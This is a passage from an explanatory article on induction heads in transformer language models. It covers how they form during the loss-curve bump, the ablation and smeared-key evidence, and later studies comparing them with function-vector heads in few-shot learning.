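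The Qwen team measured perplexity, accuracy and stability but did not test whether gated models are easier to interpret. It has released models without attention sinks, so an interpretability group could test this by training the same kind of sparse autoencoder on a gated and an ungated model and comparing the features.

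## How did a bump in a training curve lead to induction heads?

An attention sink lets a head stay inactive until the text meets some condition. For an induction head, the condition is that the current token has appeared earlier in the text. The head then raises the probability of the token that followed that earlier appearance.

During training, a language model's loss usually falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but early on it briefly falls faster again, making a small bump in the loss curve. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic reported that induction heads form during this bump. They argued that these heads may account for most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use material in the prompt to predict better without any change to its weights.

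### Completing "Dursley"

Suppose a text begins "Mr Dursley was late so Mr Dursley". A two-layer model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and has just reached the second "urs". Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "ley":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at the first "ley" now also records that "urs" came before it.
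2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, "urs". It compares this query with the key of each earlier token, and the keys represent those tokens' predecessors.
3. The predecessor of the first "ley" is "urs", so "ley" gets a high score and most of the attention.
4. The head copies the identity of "ley" itself to the current position, which makes "ley" more probable as the next token.

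The table shows the second head's attention, using invented scores. The five tokens left out also score 0.

| Token | Predecessor recorded in its vector | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | None | 4 | 1.8% |
| Mr | Start marker | 0 | 0.03% |
| D | Mr | 0 | 0.03% |
| urs | D | 0 | 0.03% |
| ley | urs | 8 | 97.9% |
| was | ley | 0 | 0.03% |

The first "urs" has no earlier occurrence to match, so the start marker would get 95% of the attention. Elhage and colleagues, who described induction heads in their 2021 framework paper, found that the heads do nothing in such cases, as happens with other attention sinks.

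The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A model that had only memorized which words tend to follow others could not do this. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that the result looks "more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm".

### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, a head can't match on a token's predecessor, because the token's vector doesn't yet contain anything about its neighbours. Let *e*(ley) be the starting vector of "ley", let *P* be the matrix by which the previous-token head copies information, and let *M* be the matrix that the induction head uses to compare tokens. Leaving out what the first layer adds to the current token, the score for "ley" is

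*e*(urs)ᵀ*M*[*e*(ley) + *Pe*(urs)] = *e*(urs)ᵀ*Me*(ley) + *e*(urs)ᵀ*MPe*(urs)

The first term on the right compares "urs" with "ley", which doesn't help find a repetition. The second compares "urs" with the predecessor of "ley", and training can make this term large whenever the two are the same token. A one-layer model has only the first term.

Two short texts show the consequence:

| Text | Token that followed "urs" before |
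|---|---|
| urs ley … pot ters … urs | ley |
| urs ters … pot ley … urs | ters |

Both texts contain the same tokens in a different order. Without position information, a one-layer model gives each token the same score in both, adds up the same value vectors and makes the same prediction, so it can't be right both times. Position information would help only if names recurred at predictable distances.

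One-layer models do use a cruder kind of copying. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in these models raise or lower the probability of patterns of the form "A … B C", which they call skip-trigrams. For example, after "perfect" has appeared in a text, a head may make "perfect" more likely to follow the word "are". In the one-layer model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied in this way.

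This method also makes odd mistakes, because a head computes where to attend separately from what it copies. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

### Testing the mechanism

To check that the induction heads were finding repetitions rather than relying on which words usually go together in ordinary text, Elhage and colleagues gave the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one.

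They also checked the weights. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative if the vector is reversed. If a matrix converts attended tokens into predictions, a positive eigenvalue means that some group of tokens makes the same group more likely, which is a form of copying. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. An induction head should have mostly positive eigenvalues in both the matrix that copies tokens and the matrix that matches them (*MP* in the formula above), and all the induction heads in the model did. The researchers had picked these heads for using an earlier head's output, which alone would not have made the eigenvalues positive.

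A software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads in one of their diagrams. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. This complicates the two-head account slightly but doesn't contradict it. A head with information about several preceding tokens can match a short phrase instead of a single token.

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers who were also studying induction heads to comment, and published two replications with their paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer models without feedforward layers. His group replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized version and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from removing the head.

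| Idealized attention | Share of the loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head attends only to the previous token | 99% |
| Induction head attends to the first token and to exact one-token matches | About 65% |
| The same, plus matches on two tokens in a row | A further 10% |

The simple description of the previous-token head is therefore almost complete, but about a quarter of the induction head's contribution is still unexplained. Scherlis noted that the head's copying includes some fuzzy matching of tokens with similar meanings.

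In the other replication, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found probable induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available model families. When he repeated a paragraph of *Harry Potter* in the input, almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

GPT-2 can also get the same result in a different way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This requires the residual stream to contain position information, and in Anthropic's models it did not. Researchers therefore can't assume that two heads with the same behaviour have the same mechanism.

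### Did the bump come before the heads?

The contributions statement in the 2021 paper credits Chris Olah with discovering induction heads, and the one in the 2022 paper credits him with first discovering the bump, in a two-layer model. He then had the idea of checking which tokens' losses changed most over the bump, and connected it to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson did most of the work that followed, with Olah as her mentor. Neither statement dates either discovery.

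Olah told the story as a mystery in *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, a guest lecture he gave in Stanford's CS25 before either paper came out. He began with the strange discovery that models suddenly become much better during training at predicting tokens late in a text. This change appears in models with two attention layers but not in models with one, so he took both kinds apart to compare them. He found that only the two-layer models had induction heads, and proposed that the formation of these heads causes the change.

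The lecture suggests that the bump led to the heads, but it may not follow the order of events, since speakers have good reason to open with a puzzle. In the lecture, Olah started from the improvement on late tokens and then pointed out the little bump in the loss curve, whereas the later contributions statement implies that he saw the bump first and linked it to in-context learning afterwards.

The induction heads were published first, in December 2021, and the bump followed in March 2022. Elhage and colleagues reported that they found the heads by reverse engineering a small model. They noticed that several heads in the second layer built their keys from the output of one head in the first, and asked what the combination was for. They could have asked this without seeing a bump in the loss curve. The lecture already covers both finds, so the order of publication doesn't show which was discovered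 first.

So it's unclear from the record whether Olah found the heads by investigating the bump or already knew about them and used them to explain it. But much of the work was deliberate. Olah's group was trying to reverse engineer language models and had chosen the simplest ones for that reason. The bump was an anomaly in the sense used earlier, and Olah followed it up with a planned comparison of individual tokens.

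### What changes during the bump

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models, using snapshots saved during a single training run of each. The small models had one to six layers, and half of them lacked feedforward layers. A series of full-scale models had between 13 million and 13 billion weights.

They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late in a text than near its start, an approach they took from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues. Their score is

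in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. In describing their main result, however, the researchers subtract the other way round and give positive numbers. The figures below do the same.

Before the bump, the models' loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) After the bump, the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed close to that for the rest of training. A drop of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability given to the correct token by *e*^0.4, or about 1.5, so a model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 20% at the 50th position would give it about 30% at the 500th.

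Most of this improvement happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 2% of the way through for the large models. The technical details of the paper give a range of about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. Four things changed together:

- in-context learning improved sharply;
- induction heads formed;
- the loss curve had its bump;
- the pattern of losses across 10,000 individual tokens began to change in a new direction.

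None of the four happened in the one-layer models, which Olah puts at about 0.1 nats in the Stanford CS25 lecture.

The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, so most new abilities change it too little to notice. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic, for example, would not show up in the curve. A visible bump therefore suggests that the model's predictions changed on a large share of the text.

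They compared the models' predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the bump. Most of the differences involved repeated tokens. After the bump, the models were much better at predicting "leys", the last token of "The Dursleys", because the phrase occurs several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice already. An induction head should produce both changes. The mistake is especially informative, because a general improvement in a model's English would not make it expect another "Dursley".

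The researchers also considered whether a scheduled change in training could have caused the bump, and thought not. Their evidence is a little weaker for the small models, because the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, inside the window in which those models changed. But the one-layer models trained on the same schedule and had no bump. Some of the small models also trained on a different dataset, containing only books, and went through the same change.

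### Moving the bump

These observations show that induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but something else could cause both. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the design of the model so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, the key for token *j* is a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

new *k*ⱼ = *σ*(*α*)*k*ⱼ + (1 − *σ*(*α*))*k*ⱼ₋₁

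Each head learns its own number *α*, and the function *σ* converts it into a value between 0 and 1. If *σ*(*α*) is 0.1, the key for "ley" is 10% "ley" and 90% "urs". A head can then match the current "urs" with the "urs" before "ley" without relying on an earlier head, so one layer is enough.

If induction heads cause the improvement, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the change, and a deeper model might do so earlier. The one-layer model did develop in-context learning that an ordinary one lacks, and the two-layer model developed it sooner than an ordinary one. If other mechanisms had contributed a large part of the improvement, you might have expected only some of it to come sooner and the rest at the usual time.

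Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the *minimal* mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, meaning that a model needs nothing more elaborate to get that increase. Larger models may still have other mechanisms, which the experiment can't rule out because the technical details list smeared-key models with only one and two layers. Smeared keys could also make it easier for heads to use the previous token in other ways.

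### Removing the heads one at a time

The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads in the small models, at many points in training. Deleting a head can be misleading when other heads depend on it. If you delete the previous-token head, the induction head no longer attends to the right place, so part of the damage comes from disrupting the induction head.

To separate the two, the researchers ran each model twice. In the first run, they saved all the attention weights. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and made every head use the saved weights, so later heads still attended to the same places. They call this a pattern-preserving ablation.

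In small models without feedforward layers, induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning from the start of the change until the end of training. Removing most of the other heads *increased* the in-context learning score, because the score measures how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. Some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or by copying from earlier in the text. If a model loses some of its general knowledge, its predictions worsen most near the start, where there is less to copy, so the gap widens.

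The results are harder to interpret in models with feedforward layers. Deleting a head changes the input to those layers and may disrupt their units even if the head had no real role. Deletion can also hide a head's importance if another head can supply the same information to a feedforward unit that needs it.

The researchers had no explanation for two exceptions. In the six-layer model with feedforward layers, removing one induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. In the six-layer model without feedforward layers, a head that was not an induction head had an effect on the model's predictions similar to that of an induction head.

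They did no ablations on the full-scale models because these would have taken too much compute. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes longer. They estimated that the total compute grows with the number of weights to the power of 1.33, so a model with 1,000 times as many weights would need about 10,000 times as much.

### Heads that do more than copy

People usually use "in-context learning" to mean something harder than repeating a name, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models can also match tokens that are similar but not identical. The rule "A was followed by B, so A will be followed by B" then becomes "something like A was followed by something like B". They compare this to a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts by finding the most similar earlier case.

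As evidence, they present three heads from their model with 13 billion weights. They tested these heads on repeated random tokens to show that they are induction heads. The prefix-matching score is the share of a head's attention that goes to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the head raises the probability of the token it attends to rather than that of other tokens.

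| What the head does | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps translate between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When the model processes a sentence that has already appeared in another language, the translation head attends to the word whose translation comes next. Word order differs between languages, so the head has to skip back and forth. Its low copying score makes it a marginal induction head by the researchers' definition. They suspect later layers have to process its output before it affects the prediction.

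Olah designed a nonsense task for the pattern-matching head. Each line names a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, and ends in a number from 0 to 3 that depends on the combination of categories. For example, "June lion" is 0 and "blue cherry" is 3. When the model predicts the number, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. If it spread its attention evenly over four equally common combinations, the figure would be about 25%.

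These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute to more abstract learning. But the researchers chose them because they were striking, and the examples don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on induction heads.

### How strong is the case?

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence that induction heads are responsible for some in-context learning separately from their evidence that the heads are responsible for most of it.

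| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feedforward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The argument for large models rests partly on continuity across model sizes. Models of every size with more than one layer go through the same change, with similar amounts of in-context learning before and after it, so the researchers ask where the mechanism could start to differ. They also warn against extrapolating across such a wide range of sizes, and list several problems.

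The timing is less certain for the full-scale models. The researchers had 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one, each taken after twice as many training steps as the one before. With so few snapshots, two changes can seem simultaneous even if one came well before the other.

A more serious possibility is that the bump occurs when a model learns to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads are one such combination, but a large model has many more heads and could form other useful combinations at the same time, which might account for more of the improvement. The smeared-key experiment counts against this explanation in small models, because smeared keys allow induction in a single layer, where heads can't combine.

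The last problem is that other mechanisms may produce some of the in-context learning later in training. The score stays near 0.4 after the bump, but the model's loss keeps falling at both the 50th and the 500th token, and a reduction of 0.4 is harder to achieve from a lower starting loss. Olsson and colleagues are therefore more confident that induction heads explain in-context learning at the time of the bump than at the end of training.

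The score is also nearly the same for models of very different sizes, from two layers to 13 billion weights, which the researchers find strange. Using positions other than the 50th and 500th makes little difference. Large models predict better than small ones everywhere in a text, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. A small model's loss might fall from 4.0 to 3.6 between the two positions and a large model's from 2.6 to 2.2, and both would score −0.4. The researchers suggest that large models need less information from the text because they have already learned more about the world. They have no explanation for why large models' greater ability so exactly offsets the greater difficulty of improving further.

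Few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples, drew attention to in-context learning in GPT-3. A two-layer model presumably has very little of this ability, yet its score is about as high as that of a model with 13 billion weights, so the score must miss most of it. Even a complete explanation of the score would leave few-shot learning in large models unexplained, and later researchers tested the role of induction heads in that ability directly.

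## Do induction heads explain in-context learning in large models?

Researchers use "in-context learning" for both few-shot learning and the fall in a model's loss between the 50th and the 500th token, which the 2022 score measures. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, trace much of the dispute over induction heads to this double meaning. They call the 2022 score the token-loss difference and keep "in-context learning" for few-shot learning.

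Different in-context learning tasks can require different mechanisms. Suppose a prompt lists "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" and ends with "Peru:". An induction head has no earlier "Peru" to match. If it treated any country as a match, it would make the wrong answers "Paris" and "Tokyo" more likely. The model has to identify the task as naming capitals and get "Lima" from its weights. But if the prompt labels film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", the right label already appears in the prompt, and a head that copies the label of a similar review will often be right.

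Tests in large models also use a looser definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues found it much harder to analyse the weights of large models with feedforward layers, so they defined the heads by their copying behaviour. Later researchers usually rank heads only by their prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens, also called the induction score, so a head can rank highly without relying on the two-head mechanism.

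### Removing one head in a hundred

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested few-shot learning in two models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They took the 1% or 3% of heads that ranked highest as induction heads (1% is about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads) and replaced their outputs with their averages over ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

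Some of the tasks used invented rules. In the repetition task, the prompt labels sequences like "X H X H" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar". In the word-pair tasks, a fruit followed by an animal might be "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". The table shows Llama's accuracy with 10 examples, except in the last row, which uses 20.

| Task | Intact | Without 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without 3% induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
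|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

Guessing would score 50% in every row but the last, so Llama had almost lost the ability to do the letter tasks. InternLM2 lost less. Its accuracy on repetition fell from 88.1% to 73.4% with 1% of the induction heads removed, and only to 72.5% with 3% removed.

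Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved a model's accuracy on ordinary language tasks. On a test of whether a sentence is subjective, removing induction heads that made up 1% of Llama's heads cut this gain by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, removing the induction heads cut the gain by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate-speech detection was the only task where removing induction heads did not clearly reduce the gain more than removing random ones.

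The word-pair results suggest that the heads can match words that are similar but not identical. For the two-label tasks, the researchers left out examples like "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark", so the model had to match categories. In one prompt, a head processing the end of "grape" attended to words that had followed other fruits.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a related kind of loose matching mathematically. Suppose a head compares the last two tokens with every earlier pair and adds *s* to a pair's score for each matching token. If the text contains one pair with two matching tokens, one with one and one with none, softmax divides the attention among them in the ratio *e*²ˢ : *e*ˢ : 1.

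| *s* | Both tokens match | One matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The head uses only exact matches when *s* is large, but also uses partial matches when *s* is small, much as older statistical language models fell back on shorter phrases when a longer one was rare. The proof constructs a circuit that does this, so it shows that two layers can compute it but doesn't show that trained models have learned to.

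### Heads that carry a summary of the task

A different set of heads seems to handle prompts like the one about capitals. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them in four steps:

1. They gave a model many prompts with examples of one task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was.
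3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced one head's output with its average from the first step, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They added up the averages of the heads with the largest effects.

The sum is a function vector, a summary of the task that doesn't include any particular question or answer. In GPT-J, it came from 10 of the model's 448 heads. The researchers added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation.

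| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These scores cover only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten proper examples, but one vector still recovers a large part of what the examples provided. It also works in ordinary sentences. When a prompt ended by saying that a word "can be understood as a synonym for", the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J produced the word's opposite from 2.4% to 52.7%.

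Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would. But not all of them show this pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, by both induction score and function-vector score. In seven models, the top 2% by each score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. In most models, however, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector score. Removing one kind of head can therefore remove some of the other kind's function.

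To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, the researchers removed the top induction heads but spared any in the top 2% for function vectors. They then removed the top function-vector heads but spared the top induction heads. They tested each model on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads this way did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind did about equal harm.

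On the token-loss difference, however, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although this gap narrowed as models got larger. Olsson and colleagues were therefore largely right about what they measured, but it was a poor guide to few-shot learning.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. A head gets a high function-vector score by improving few-shot answers, so that ranking selects heads that matter for this kind of task, while the induction ranking uses only random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for ranking and testing, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sparing the top 2% also doesn't fully separate the two functions, since many of the remaining function-vector heads still have fairly high induction scores. But neither point explains why removing the other induction heads did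 so little harm.

Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from the heads they removed, which may explain part of their result. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without excluding function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy also fell more than when they removed random heads.

Crosbie and Shutova partly answer this objection with another test, in which they left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that an induction head would attend to. Blocking this attention in 1% of the heads lowered Llama's accuracy on repetition to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% that resulted from removing the heads. In InternLM2, blocking did more harm than removal. The damage therefore came from losing this attention pattern. In the letter tasks, however, the blocked tokens were the labels, colons and line breaks. Function-vector heads also attend to labels, so the test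 doesn't show whether a head copies a label or uses the labels to work out the task.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova used classification tasks, in which the right label is nearly always in the prompt. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks are like naming a country's capital, where the prompt contains no answer to copy.

### Results from 2026

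In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models with up to 3 billion weights. They trained one in the usual way, grew another from four layers to 36 by copying layers during training, and built the third to run one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. They followed Yin and Steinhardt's procedure, so their result has the same weaknesses.

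When Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of the heads, the damage from losing induction heads grew steadily along the text, as expected if later tokens have more earlier text to copy from. The damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off early. The grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did, both for few-shot learning and for predicting late tokens. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. A model's reliance on induction heads therefore depends partly on how its developers build it.

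Some tasks do need induction heads. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models a few examples of the task, then asked them to recall lists in order. Removing induction heads impaired recall more than removing random ones. But even simple copying doesn't depend on attention alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in a Pythia model with 70 million weights, removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the feedforward layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the induction mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still works by matching repeated sequences.

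### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training snapshots of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when induction heads appeared and continued to rise gradually until the end of training.

Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, but those scores fell as the heads' function-vector scores rose. The researchers saw no head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a simple mechanism that makes a more powerful one easier to learn. If so, induction heads could be essential for a large model to acquire few-shot learning, even though the finished model hardly relies on them for it.

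Another possibility is that these heads always do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because they take on more functions. Yin and Steinhardt think this less likely, since removing function-vector heads without strong induction scores still hurt performance a lot. The stepping-stone explanation also doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. A direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. Yin and Steinhardt propose this experiment but didn't run it.

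### Why induction heads form suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during the training of two-layer, attention-only models. The model saw two handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and then had to give the label of one of them when it appeared again. At first it learned only that the answer was one of the two labels in the prompt, so its accuracy stayed at 50%. Then the loss dropped suddenly, induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

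To find out why the drop was sudden, the researchers fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. They call this clamping. They explain the idea with a toy model, which is easiest to follow with three single numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, that must multiply to 1:

loss = ½(1 − *abc*)²

Gradient descent increases *a* at a rate proportional to (1 − *abc*)*bc*, so *a* grows slowly while *b* and *c* are small. Suppose each number starts at 0.1 unless it is clamped at 1.

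| Clamped at 1 | Initial rate of increase of *a* |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 |
| *c* | 0.10 |
| *b* and *c* | 0.90 |

When nothing is clamped, all three numbers barely move at first. As each one grows, it speeds up the others, so a long plateau ends in a sudden drop. When two are clamped, the third grows quickly from the start and the plateau disappears.

Singh and colleagues looked for parts of the induction mechanism that behave this way, and found three:

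- attending to the previous token and copying it forward;
- matching the current token to the right earlier one;
- copying the label to the output.

With the first part clamped, the drop took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. With the first two clamped, so that the model only had to learn to copy, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau. Earlier researchers had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy to learn. The experiment suggests that the change is sudden because each part is of little use without the others. It doesn't show that any of the three has to form first.

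Experiments that varied the training data supported this division. Using more kinds of character slowed only the learning of matching, and using more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a language model with a larger vocabulary might therefore form induction heads later, though they didn't test this.

They also found that removing heads one at a time can hide what those heads contribute. Their model had eight heads in its second layer. Accuracy fell to about 98% when they removed the strongest head, and also when they removed the other seven together. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference. Induction heads can therefore be redundant in the same way as single units.

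### One jump or several?

Other experiments suggest that a model can go through several stages before it uses its context fully. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, summarize a 2024 study in which Edelman and colleagues trained models on sequences of two to eight symbols. The probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it, and the researchers kept changing these probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the context. The models' predictions went through three stages. For the sequence A B A B A C A B A, the stages would predict the next symbol like this:

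| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all symbols as equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Count how often each symbol has appeared | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Count what has followed A so far | 0% | 75% | 25% |

The last method is the best possible for this task, and it requires induction heads that attend to every symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol.

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) gave a model a problem it could not solve just by copying from the prompt. They invented three tasks, each with its own random labels for the same 64 items. A prompt showed four items with their labels from one task, then asked for the label of another item. The model had to work out which task the examples came from and recall the right label from its weights.

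A two-layer model with one head per layer learned this in three jumps:

1. It ignored the examples and guessed among the labels that the item could have, with an accuracy of 30 to 40%.
2. It used the labels in the examples but not the items they belonged to, and reached about 75%.
3. It combined each item with its label in the first layer, read those combinations in the second, and reached 100%.

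The second stage works by elimination. Suppose there are only two tasks, no two items in a task share a label, and an item is "red" in one task and "blue" in the other. If another item in the prompt is labeled "blue", the answer must be "red". With eight items per task, the wrong label is among the four labels in the prompt 4/7 of the time. The model has to guess the other 3/7 of the time, so its accuracy should be 4/7 + ½ × 3/7 = 79%. Trained models matched such predictions almost exactly.

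Minegishi and colleagues think this stage explains a puzzling 2022 finding by other researchers that shuffling the labels in a prompt hardly reduces few-shot accuracy. Shuffling would not affect a mechanism that ignores which label goes with which item. The attention patterns of GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, resemble those of the third stage, but Minegishi and colleagues didn't remove any of the model's heads to test their role.

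When each layer had two heads, accuracy rose smoothly instead of in jumps, but attention patterns inside the model still changed abruptly. A smooth accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing sudden is happening inside.

### What the training data has to contain

A model forms induction heads only if its training data makes them useful. Aoyama and colleagues credit Chan and colleagues (2022) with an early demonstration, using labelled images. Models learned more from context and memorized less when similar images came in clusters, images of the same class varied and the classes themselves changed. The only change that produced a lot of both kinds of learning was making a few classes very common and most rare, as with words in a language. According to Minegishi and colleagues, Reddy (2023) found that clustering also influences whether induction heads form.

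The ability to learn from context can also fade during training. When Kapl and colleagues trained image models on labels that never changed, the models first learned to use the examples in the prompt, then gradually stopped as they memorized the labels. The grown and looped models kept more of this ability.

Aoyama and colleagues trained models on a billion tokens of web text, varying how many text segments contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens. More repetition gave stronger induction heads but didn't change when they began to form. The heads never formed in the run with the least repetition (30% of segments). They also failed to form when the model saw no more than 16 tokens at a time, a span that contains few repetitions.

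### Can researchers predict sudden changes?

Induction heads are a convenient test case for studying training because they form early, even in tiny models, and TransformerLens, an interpretability library, includes a test for them. Singh and colleagues say the original discovery inspired them, though they also wanted to know why in-context learning can fade. They hoped that studying a mechanism's parts separately would let researchers predict a network's behaviour without training it for a long time and waiting for a phase change.

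The best result so far is a formula for when induction heads begin to form. If a model processes *B* texts of *C* tokens at each training step, Aoyama and colleagues estimate the number of steps as

steps = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

With batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With batches of 512 texts, it gives about 780 steps, or 407 million tokens. With larger batches, the change therefore comes after fewer steps but more tokens. The number of weights made no significant difference. This suggests that the window of a few billion tokens in the 2022 paper resulted from how Anthropic trained its models, rather than from a general property of transformers.

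The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. That is impressive, but the number of tokens per step ranged from about 500 to 2 million, and over such a wide range individual predictions can be far off without lowering the correlation much. The researchers repeated six of the training setups from different random starting points and got similar timings.

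The formula predicts when a known change will happen, and researchers had to observe that change in many training runs to fit the formula's three constants. It does not predict other mechanisms, such as function-vector heads, which appear much later in training and strengthen gradually. None of these studies predicted a new capability before anyone had seen it in a model.
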